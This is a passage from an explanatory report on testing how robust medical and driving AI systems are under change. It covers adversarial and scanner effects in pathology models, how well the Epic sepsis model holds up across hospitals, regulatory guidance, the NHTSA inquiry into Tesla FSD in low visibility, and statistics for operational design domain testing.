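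Design details can also reverse the ranking. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) improved both types of model by changing the layers that first process the image. Their convolutional network was the most robust to the kind of attack used in training, while their transformer was the most robust to other kinds. In Bunzel's figures, a convolutional network leads the main CIFAR-10 ranking and a transformer leads on ImageNet.

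Since the kidney study, transformers have become the usual design for pathology foundation models. Foundation models are large networks that learn from huge collections of slides, mostly without diagnoses, and turn each image into a list of numbers. Developers then train a much smaller classifier on these numbers for a particular task. Yajnik and colleagues found that twelve such models were generally more robust than two convolutional networks, and that robustness stopped improving beyond roughly 300 to 600 million parameters, the values a network adjusts in training. The foundation models had also learned from far more tissue images, so we can't conclude from this comparison that their design made them more robust.

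The clearest evidence that transformers are not inherently safe comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*. They used 900 images and one foundation model to produce a single noise pattern in about 13 minutes. Adding this pattern to new images lowered that model's accuracy from 97.4 to 12.3 percent on a task with nine tissue classes, where guessing would give about 11 percent. The same pattern, without adjustment, lowered the accuracy of another model, Virchow2, from 97.2 to 25.5 percent. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

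The pattern changed pixels by up to 20 of 255 brightness levels, about 50 times as much as the strongest attack in the kidney table, so the two results are compatible. Wang and colleagues also applied the pattern to two convolutional networks, whose accuracy on one dataset fell from 92.8 to 46.9 percent and from 83.1 to 20.0 percent. Because they had optimised the pattern on a transformer, the figures can't be used to tell which type is weaker. Choosing a transformer is therefore not a good reason to skip a test.

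### Hospital and scanner signatures

Tissue images also vary without any attacker, because laboratories use different stains and scanners, which leave traces in the image. If one hospital sends mostly slides of aggressive cancers, a classifier could rely on these traces to identify aggressive cancer, much as the pneumonia model relied on hooks in X-rays.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured whether foundation models represent the tissue or the hospital more strongly. Their robustness index compares the two influences. Suppose that, of the images a model represents as most similar to a given slide, 30 share its cancer type and 40 share its hospital. The hospital then dominates, which corresponds to an index below 1. Of ten public models, only one scored above 1, and only slightly. Classifiers built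 on these models also tended to confuse a cancer with other types from the same hospital, so the problem affected diagnoses as well as the internal numbers.

Later tests cover more models and hospitals. PathoROB, a benchmark built around a robustness index, has 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). Tests across 20 models showed persistent sensitivity to differences between centres. An average can hide the worst cases. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) scores each image separately and finds that every model for small image tiles has some images on which the hospital or another irrelevant factor outweighs the biology. Four models for whole slides ranged from mostly influenced by biology to strongly dominated by irrelevant factors.

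Scanning the same slides on two machines gives a cleaner comparison, because the tissue is identical. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites one such experiment, in which the AUC stayed largely stable while calibration shifted. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 percent of the slides to which it gives an 80 percent chance of cancer do contain cancer. Suppose a laboratory urgently reviews every slide above 50 percent, and a new scanner lowers all the model's estimates by 20 percentage points. A slide that used to score 60 percent would now score 40 percent and no longer get an urgent review. The AUC wouldn't change, because the model would still rank the slides in the same order. A test for a new scanner should therefore measure calibration too, or at least the errors at the laboratory's threshold.

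Several teams now retrain foundation models to give similar numbers for the same tissue under different stains and scanners. An assessor should ask which scanners the teams used. *HERO* (2026) points out that current evaluations mostly use tiles, while doctors need to know how the complete system performs on whole slides from different institutions.

### How realistic is a deliberate attack?

Tamponi and colleagues contrast the kidney study with one on tuberculosis, and consider deliberate manipulation a plausible risk in digital pathology. Wang and colleagues describe how an attacker could alter stored images, intercept slides sent for a second opinion or tamper with the glass slides during manufacture.

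Sceptics argue that an attack strong enough to work is often easy to detect. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 alters images so much that even simple detectors find nearly all the attacked images. Wang and colleagues' smaller detector caught 99.7 percent of attacked tiles but also flagged 1.3 percent of clean ones. A detector may do worse against an attacker who knows about it. When the team defended the models by blurring the images, the original attack largely failed, but a new version that took the blur into account succeeded.

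A pathologist is another safeguard, because the noise barely changes how the tissue looks to a person. Pathologists can check a predicted cancer subtype, but this safeguard works much less well for a model that predicts a patient's response to treatment, since a mistake may not become apparent for months.

Someone with access to a hospital's image archive might also find it easier to delete a slide or change a report than to calculate a noise pattern. The experiments show that the models are vulnerable, but they don't measure how likely an attack is. The likelihood depends on who can alter an image before it reaches the model, what they would gain and whether a pathologist looks at every slide. A change of scanner or stain is far more predictable than an attack, so a laboratory with limited time should test for that first.

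## Sepsis prediction in hospitals: one model in different places

A model can perform differently in a new hospital even if it doesn't use scanner images. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many US hospitals run software that checks patients' electronic records for signs of sepsis and alerts staff. One of the most common programs is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems. Epic's record software covers about 57 percent of US hospital beds, according to TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases*.

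The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score above which staff receive an alert. The first version, from 2018, is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient. The second, from 2022, combines many decision trees. Neither version is a neural network, so the draft ISO standard would not cover them.

### The Michigan validation

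External validation means testing a model on data from a place or period not used to develop it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the first version at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of the hospitalisations.

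Epic's fact sheet listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). At Michigan, the model's AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

With a cut-off of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18 percent), but still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Only 843 of the alerts, or 12 percent, were for patients who had sepsis. Of these patients, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, and they are the patients for whom an alert is most useful.

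Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study, objecting that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Choosing another cut-off would have changed the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but it could not have raised the AUC, which summarises performance over all cut-offs.

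The two sides also defined sepsis differently, with Epic relying on billing codes and the Michigan team looking for the clinical onset. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that billing codes alone were imprecise and had little clinical meaning, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

### Other hospitals and the second version

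Michigan's result falls between the worst and best published validations of the first version, which had AUCs of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. TechTarget reports that researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, pooled 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools and found a mean AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Their search ended in August 2025, before anyone had published a validation of the second version at several health systems.

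In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had fine-tuned the second version of the model on its own past patients. To make the sites comparable, they set each site's cut-off so that the model caught 60 percent of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

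| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis who trigger no alert | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Alerted patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

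The second version did better than the first at every site. Epic's own figures for it, 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, also proved reasonably accurate, but a hospital could not have used them to choose a cut-off. If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have missed more than 40 percent of its sepsis cases, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's cut-off of 14.

In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations still used the first.

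### Why the results moved

Sepsis is easier to predict in some patients than in others. Patients who arrive with an infection tend to have a simpler illness than those who develop sepsis after a week in hospital. At Emory, 72 percent of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39 percent at Michigan. Michigan and Oregon contributed only specialist referral centres, whose patients stay longer and have more complicated conditions. An earlier comparison of hospitals was consistent with this. The first version of the model did worse where there was more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

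The definition of sepsis also affects the score. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a case when a patient showed signs of organ damage and staff had ordered a laboratory culture and given antibiotics. This definition is closer to the illness than a billing code is, but it leaves out any patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated. If the model also missed that patient, the mistake does not appear in the results.

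A correct prediction of sepsis can come too late to be useful. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. A high score after such an order improves the model's measured accuracy, but the doctor learns little from it. The second version did better on timing. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before staff had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis).

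Even with the same model, patients and cut-off, the share of correct alerts also depends on how researchers count them. If each patient counts once, 13 percent of those flagged at Michigan developed sepsis. If every 15-minute score counts separately, and an alert is correct only if sepsis follows within four hours, the figure falls to 2 percent. The first figure is relevant to a hospital that wants a daily list of patients to watch, and the second to one that wants to page a nurse at each alert.

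Local practice also determines what data the model receives. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a complete blood count is not available yet, so the study excluded patients whose sepsis began in that period. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10 percent at Emory, partly because hospitals differ in how quickly they take and process blood. The model detected 60 percent of the remaining cases at both hospitals, but if the excluded patients count as missed, it detected about 42 percent of all cases at Michigan and 54 percent at Emory.

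### How the rate of sepsis changes the meaning of an alert

MetroHealth had the highest AUC in the table, but a smaller share of its alerts were right than at Oregon. The reason is prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition. Let p be the prevalence, s the sensitivity (another name for recall) and c the specificity (the share of healthy patients for whom it stays silent). The share of alerts that are right is then

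s × p / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p))

Suppose a model has 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, and two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients.

| | 10% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without the condition | 900 | 980 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 80 of 170, or 47% | 16 of 114, or 14% |

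The model is unchanged, but six in seven of its alerts at the second hospital are false, so a nurse there may start to ignore them. The same formula explains MetroHealth's result. If MetroHealth had had Oregon's rate of sepsis, and the model's sensitivity and specificity there had stayed the same, about half of its alerts would have been right instead of a fifth.

A performance-drop test on AUC would not detect this change, because AUC does not depend on prevalence. A hospital considering a model should therefore ask for its sensitivity and specificity at a stated cut-off and apply them to the hospital's own rate of sepsis. The result is only an estimate, because sensitivity and specificity usually also change with the patients.

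### Underspecification

Besides the differences between hospitals, part of the problem is that training can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but react differently to a change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The term refers to the fact that the training data and the test do not determine which of these models the developer gets.

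One of their experiments used photographs of the retina to detect diabetic eye disease. They trained several copies of a network the same way, changing only the random numbers that set some of the starting values for fine-tuning. The copies had nearly the same AUC on ordinary test images, but their results varied much more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The team saw a similar pattern in networks that classify skin conditions, whose accuracy varied more on some skin types than in the overall test.

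The ordinary test score is therefore almost no help in choosing the copy that will work best with the new camera. Testing every copy on images from that camera would show which ones work better, but the developer can do this only after thinking of the camera and getting the images.

The finding also means that a validation may not hold after a company retrains the model. Even if the new version gets the same score on the same kind of data, it may handle an unfamiliar hospital differently from the old one. Each of the four health systems in the 2026 study had its own fine-tuned version of the Epic model, so a fifth hospital would get a version that none of them had tested.

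### Checking a model before and after it goes live

The safest way for a hospital to validate a model is to run it silently, which means that the software calculates scores for current patients without showing them to anyone, and researchers later compare the scores with the patients' outcomes. The four health systems could not do this with the second version because they already depended on sepsis alerts, so they switched to it and ran the old version silently instead. Their study is external in time but not in place, since it used patients from after the fine-tuning but from the same health systems. It therefore does not show how the model performs without fine-tuning.

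If a model ranks patients well but its probabilities are too high or too low, the hospital can recalibrate it. This means adjusting the probabilities to local results without retraining the model. In the simplest case, only the prevalence has changed, from p₁ where the model was trained to p₂ in the new hospital:

new odds = old odds × [p₂ / (1 − p₂)] / [p₁ / (1 − p₁)]

If a model was trained where 10 percent of patients had sepsis and is used where 2 percent do, recalibrating it for the lower rate changes an estimate of 30 percent to about 7 percent. Recalibration does not change how the model ranks patients by risk, so it could not have fixed the first Epic model at Michigan, which ranked them badly. Fine-tuning can change the ranking, but it needs more local data and produces a new model that needs its own validation.

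Wong, Currey and colleagues compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Performance followed each group's rate of sepsis, with no other major differences. Epic's separate model for children did much worse. Across eight emergency departments in New York, it found 36 percent of 189 cases among 166,943 visits, and only 22 percent of the cases in Black children. It did worse in smaller hospitals, whereas the adult model did worse in specialist centres. So a hospital cannot assume that a weakness in one model will appear in another, even one from the same company.

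TechTarget also reports that 99 percent of the children for whom the children's model raised no alert did not have sepsis. This is weak evidence that the model works, because sepsis was so rare that the figure would have been 99.9 percent for a program that never raised an alert.

After a hospital starts using a model, it has to watch for drift. It can monitor the inputs, for example by checking whether a laboratory has changed its units, or the outputs, such as the number of alerts per 100 patients. Both checks are quick because nobody has to establish who had sepsis. But a rise in alerts could mean the model has got worse or more patients are ill.

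Monitoring the errors themselves is more informative but slower. Suppose a hospital has 20 sepsis cases a month and the model catches 60 percent of them. The hospital would need about five months, or 100 cases, to estimate that figure to within 10 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. A small hospital might use a failing model for most of a year before its own data showed the decline clearly. Hospitals that use the same version could pool their results and detect a general fault sooner, but pooling can hide a fault that affects only one of them.

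The alerts also affect the data that the hospital uses to judge them. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which makes the patient more likely to meet the definition of sepsis and makes the alert look correct. Or the doctor may treat the infection early enough to prevent organ damage, which makes a useful alert look false. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked for the first effect by comparing sepsis rates before and after the switch, and found no significant change. That is some reassurance, but all four systems had used Epic's earlier alerts for years, so the rates before the switch may already have included the same effect.

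### What medical regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as medical devices. Its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) classifies a program that analyses patient records and alerts staff to sepsis as a device, partly because staff have too little time to check the reasons for an urgent alert. MedCity News (2026) reports that many sepsis tools have nevertheless operated without FDA review as general decision support.

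A smaller company, Bayesian Health (2026), received the first FDA clearance for a continuous AI sepsis monitor. According to the FDA's (2026) clearance document, dated 30 April, the device is for adults in acute care, and the company has not validated it for maternity patients, people who had surgery in the past 90 minutes or trauma patients whose condition is not yet stable.

The company obtained clearance by showing that its device was substantially equivalent to an earlier one, Sepsis ImmunoScore. The earlier device makes one prediction for each patient whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis, while the new one monitors all patients. By Bayesian Health's figures, sepsis affects 20 to 40 percent of suspected patients but only 2 to 4 percent of all acute patients. With the sensitivity and specificity from the worked example, 77 percent of alerts would be correct at a prevalence of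 30 percent but only 20 percent at 3 percent, so devices with the same legal purpose can need very different evidence.

Several documents describe the evidence regulators want, and their status has changed recently.

| Subject | Status in December 2026 | Relevance to robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-support software | Final FDA guidance, January 2026 | Treats sepsis alerts as devices |
| AI-enabled devices | FDA draft, January 2025 | Testing on representative patients, bias, monitoring for drift |
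| Planned changes to AI devices | Final FDA guidance, December 2024, with a new version in August 2025 | Tests that a company must specify before it updates a model |
| Clinical evaluation of medical software | FDA guidance withdrawn, January 2026 | Had covered clinical evidence for software |
| Performance in actual use | FDA request for comment, September 2025 | Ways to detect and respond to drift |
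| Good machine learning practice | Final international principles, January 2025 | Independent test data, clinically relevant tests, monitoring |

The draft on AI-enabled devices is the most relevant to a hospital model. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes it as covering a product from design to monitoring after sale. *AI as health care* (Hogan Lovells) lists validation across representative populations and monitoring for drift among the draft's expectations. The FDA put the final version on its second-priority list for fiscal 2026 and has since made it a top priority for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The agency has also withdrawn its older guidance on the clinical evaluation of software (Mondaq, 2026, *"Deregulation" On The Menu*), so for now developers have less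 official advice on clinical evidence than they had in 2025.

Under the guidance on planned changes, which covers retraining, a company can submit a plan with its application that describes future changes to the model, how it will make and test them, and their risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company doesn't need a new application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). For a sepsis model, this could allow yearly retraining or fine-tuning at each hospital. Such a plan should include tests on data from unfamiliar hospitals because, with underspecification, a new version can do as well as the old one on the original test and still be less robust.

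In its 2025 request for comment, the FDA asked how developers and hospitals measure how well AI devices perform in actual use, and what should prompt them to act when performance declines. It listed changes in clinical practice, patients and data inputs as possible causes of decline. The request created no new duties, and the international principles, from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, are not binding either. The principles call for monitoring after release and for tests under clinically relevant conditions, using data that are independent of the training data and representative of the intended patients. Neither these principles nor the FDA's general guidance sets a minimum AUC or a largest acceptable drop between hospitals.

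*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020, and found no publicly reported multi-site evaluation for 93 of them. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined 903 devices and found clinical performance studies for 505. Only 29 percent of those studies gave results by sex, and 23 percent addressed age groups. Both reviews relied largely on the summaries that the FDA publishes, so some companies may have submitted more evidence than the public can see. A hospital that wants to buy a device has to ask the company for any unpublished evidence.

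## Automated driving: tests tied to the conditions of use

A sepsis model stays in one hospital, but a car can drive out of a shaded street into low sun within seconds. The US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating how Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, performs under such changes. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. It relies on cameras alone, and glare, fog or dust can block much of their view.

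### The Tesla visibility investigation

NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes. By March 2026 it had identified nine, in which one person died and another was injured. It then moved to a more detailed stage covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). This stage typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

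The suspected defect is in the software that should detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA has reviewed, this software either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

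These findings concern particular crashes, and NHTSA has not concluded that the cars have a safety defect. It is still examining how well the current software detects poor visibility, whether drivers get enough time to react, which cars have an updated version, and whether six more recent incidents are related.

Tesla began developing the update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which does not mean it would have prevented them. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update. In 2025, Tesla also said publicly that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Outsiders have little means of checking this. One of Tesla's replies is entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's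 *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

The count of nine crashes may be too low, because Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labels prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly. The count also doesn't give a crash rate. In a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked how many miles Tesla's cars drive with FSD each month, but not how many of those miles are in fog or glare. Even a complete answer would not show whether FSD crashes more often per mile in fog than in clear weather.

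Much of the letter could serve as a checklist for a robustness assessment. Its questions cover how many of the detector's training, validation and test examples contain fog, glare or airborne dust, how often it was right and wrong, and where Tesla set the cut-off. They also cover how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. Another question concerns a 2024 update that changed a warning about degraded performance from red to yellow and removed its chime.

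Tesla had until 12 August to answer the 24 requests, but NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The investigation was still under way when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reported on another Tesla crash, on 13 October. The driver said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was active.

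### The operational design domain

An operational design domain is a written specification of the conditions in which an automated system may operate. It can limit the road type, area, speed, time of day, weather and traffic. It is a more formal version of the intended domain in the ISO draft, and engineers use similar limits for aircraft systems.

UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response* reports, for example, that Tesla's guide for emergency services describes its robotaxi, the Cybercab, operating on highways, urban roads and rural roads, at different times of day and in moderate rain, fog or snow. A tester would need a number for "moderate", such as a visibility of at least 200 metres. dpa-AFX's *NHTSA Orders Tesla To Answer Questions On Cybercab Certification* (2026) reports that NHTSA has asked Tesla for the Cybercab's maximum speed and its restrictions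 on where and when it can operate.

Companies don't always want to publish these limits. When the Washington Post sued for safety records on Tesla vehicles, a US judge accepted that software versions and crash descriptions were confidential. But the judge could not conclude that NHTSA had shown harm from disclosing the operational design domain, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026).

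A car can easily check whether it is in the permitted area, using a map and satellite positioning, and whether it is the permitted time, using a clock. Visibility is harder to check. Software can estimate from the camera image how far away lane markings remain visible, or compare what the cameras and radar detect. A car with only cameras must judge the fog with the same sensors that the fog impairs.

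Automated driving software must recognise conditions it cannot handle early enough for a person to take over safely. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 30 metres per second, so if a person needs ten seconds to take over, the car travels some 300 metres first. If the software recognises a fog bank from only 100 metres away, that is too late for a safe handover at this speed.

With driver assistance systems, the driver remains responsible throughout, so a late warning removes much of the protection. The UN's rules on driver assistance, published in EUR-Lex, distinguish these systems from automated driving systems, which can manage every situation reasonably expected in their domain without the driver.

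An automated system therefore needs a way to end the trip safely by itself. The engineering association SAE has proposed UN guidance under which a vehicle that leaves its domain must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules while doing so (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). China's new mandatory standard requires a similar manoeuvre if a person who should take over does not. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

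As with the German speech recogniser, the limits of the domain determine what counts as a failure. In its letter, NHTSA cites a post in which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks the company whether this is accurate. If it is, FSD should drive safely in dense fog. If dense fog is outside the domain, the right test is whether the software detects the fog and warns the driver in time.

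### Known and unknown conditions

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers dangers that arise even when nothing is broken. For example, a working camera may fail to pick out a white lorry against a bright sky. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They aim to shrink both the known and the unknown hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable.

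For a known hazard, developers start with the condition that triggers it, such as low sun, and work out how it could lead to dangerous driving. They then test the system in that condition, with the sun at various angles, on wet and dry roads, and behind vehicles of different colours. If the results are not good enough, they can improve the system or exclude the condition from its domain, which helps only if the car can detect the condition.

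Developers cannot write tests for conditions they have not thought of, so they look for unknown hazards by driving long distances in varied places, changing simulations at random, studying near misses and monitoring cars after sale. They then write tests for each hazard they find. They also need to estimate the remaining risk, for example from the distance test cars have driven without showing a new kind of dangerous behaviour. The manufacturer decides how much risk is acceptable and how much driving is needed to show that the risk is within that level.

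ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this work to components that use machine learning. Suppose a car must stop for a stationary vehicle when visibility is 150 metres. The developer turns this into a limit on how often the model may miss a vehicle at each distance in such fog. The developer also sets requirements for the data, such as enough foggy scenes with different vehicles, roads and times of day, and then uses evidence from training, testing and use on the road to argue that the component is safe enough. NHTSA sought the same kind of evidence when it asked about the number of foggy and dusty examples in Tesla's data. Neither ISO document sets a general pass mark for driving in fog.

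### The UN rules of 2026

In June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They are UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The first is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale, while the second also suits countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) had already set the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles.

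The proposed global technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require a manufacturer to have a safety management system, test its vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor them after release. The manufacturer would also have to write a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Sidley notes that the draft did not prescribe a single performance figure. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's co-chair of the working group said the drafts depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

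A late amendment proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require manufacturers to document what each set of simulation tools covers and where its limits are. This is especially useful for fog. A simulator that draws fog as a uniform grey layer may leave out the glare of headlights inside it, so a system could pass thousands of simulated tests without being tested in the harder condition.

Siddartha Khastgir, a specialist in automated driving, describes the rules as technology neutral and use-case agnostic in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). They can therefore cover both a robotaxi in a desert city and a bus on a foggy coast, but the manufacturers will need different tests to support their safety cases. The rules do not cover driver assistance, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* points out,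 so they do not apply to FSD (Supervised).

### How many tests, and in what weather

A safety case that claims a low failure rate needs enough tests to support it. If a system fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence, this chance must be at most 5 percent when p is 0.001:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

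The earlier figure of 3,000 trials is therefore rounded from 2,995 tests without a failure. One failure raises the number required to about 4,740. The tests must also be independent, and 2,995 images from 100 seconds of video are not, because they all show the same stretch of road in the same light.

Requiring no failures is hard on good systems. One that fails only once in 2,000 cases, half the permitted rate, would still have a 78 percent chance of at least one failure in 2,995 tests. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a formula that limits the risk of rejecting a good system as well as the risk of accepting a bad one:

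n ≥ (z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the highest permitted failure rate and p is the rate the developer expects. α is the accepted chance of rejecting a system whose failure rate is p, β is the accepted chance of passing one whose failure rate is p₀, and z is the matching value from the normal distribution, 1.645 for 5 percent. With p₀ = 0.001, p = 0.0005 and both chances at 5 percent, the tester needs about 31,500 tests, and the system may fail about 22 of them. This is more than ten times as many tests, but a good system will usually pass.

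All these numbers are valid only if the tests are representative of actual use. For example, a system might fail in 0.1 percent of cases in clear weather but 2 percent in fog.

| Share of driving in fog | Failures in clear weather | Failures in fog | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.095% | 0.1% | About 0.2% |
| 30% | 0.07% | 0.6% | 0.67% |

The system is the same in every row. When only 5 percent of the driving is in fog, slightly more than half of all failures happen in fog. More tests in clear weather would measure the top row more precisely but would provide no information about the other two.

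### Weighting tests by how often conditions occur

In Wiesbrock's method, the tester first describes the operational design domain as a structured list of the things that can occur in it and their properties. This list divides all possible situations into classes, and each class gets a probability based on how often its situations occur. The tester then draws test cases at random with these probabilities. Combinatorial testing, a common alternative, uses a small set of cases that covers many combinations of properties, regardless of how often each occurs.

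The main example is an automatic train that has to detect obstacles on or near the track. The model for this example represents a track as a series of sections, each with a length, curvature and direction. Regional lines have more and tighter curves than high-speed lines. The model includes four types of signal, which can show different states and stand at different heights and distances from the track. The full model also includes weather, road crossings, and trains and road vehicles.

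One random draw might produce a regional line with a sharp left curve, a signal at medium distance and strong wind. The tester then picks exact values, such as the curve's radius, and runs the case, ideally in simulation, because collecting and labelling enough real footage would take a very long time.

Even this simplified railway has far too many combinations for anyone to enter a probability for each. Instead, the modeller specifies how common each property is on its own, such as the share of days with strong wind, and uses simple functions to describe how properties depend on one another. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations and can recalculate them when the modeller adds a new type of weather.

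The method can also correct the results of tests that a company has already run in the wrong proportions. Suppose a team tested the system from the table 1,000 times in clear weather, with one failure, and 1,000 times in fog, with 20. The raw failure rate is 21 in 2,000, or 1.05 percent. Weighted for a region with 5 percent fog, it is about 0.2 percent. The weighted figure has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, mainly because the clear-weather result is based on a single failure. Weighting also cannot provide a result for snow if the team never tested in snow.

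In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a train's detection system is allowed to miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. It misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average roughly meets the limit, although the system misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often. Wiesbrock would apply the limit to each group separately, which would take about 300 million tests per group under the zero-failure rule.

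### When the frequencies are wrong

The method requires an estimate of how often each condition occurs, which is often uncertain for road vehicles. Weather stations record fog, but not how many people drive through it with the system switched on. Some drivers may switch it off in fog, while others may rely on it more. The cars' own records could help, but they will undercount fog if the software fails to recognise it. Records based on Tesla's detector would have this problem if NHTSA's suspicion about the detector is correct.

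Wiesbrock argues that any approximation of the real frequencies is better than none, and cites earlier experiments in which rough statistical models did significantly better than combinatorial tests. But a wrong estimate can be worse than no estimate. If a company assumes 5 percent fog for a region that has 30 percent, it will report a failure rate of 0.2 percent instead of 0.67 percent. The unweighted tests, half of them in fog, gave 1.05 percent, which was too high but erred on the side of caution.

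A company can reduce this risk by calculating how much fog the system could tolerate. If f is the share of driving in fog, the overall failure rate in percent is 0.1 + 1.9f. With a threshold of 0.5 percent, the system passes if less than about 21 percent of driving is in fog. In a city where estimates range from 3 to 8 percent, even the highest estimate is well below that limit, so the company doesn't need a more exact figure. In a valley where estimates range from 15 to 30 percent, the company has to collect better data or restrict the system's use.

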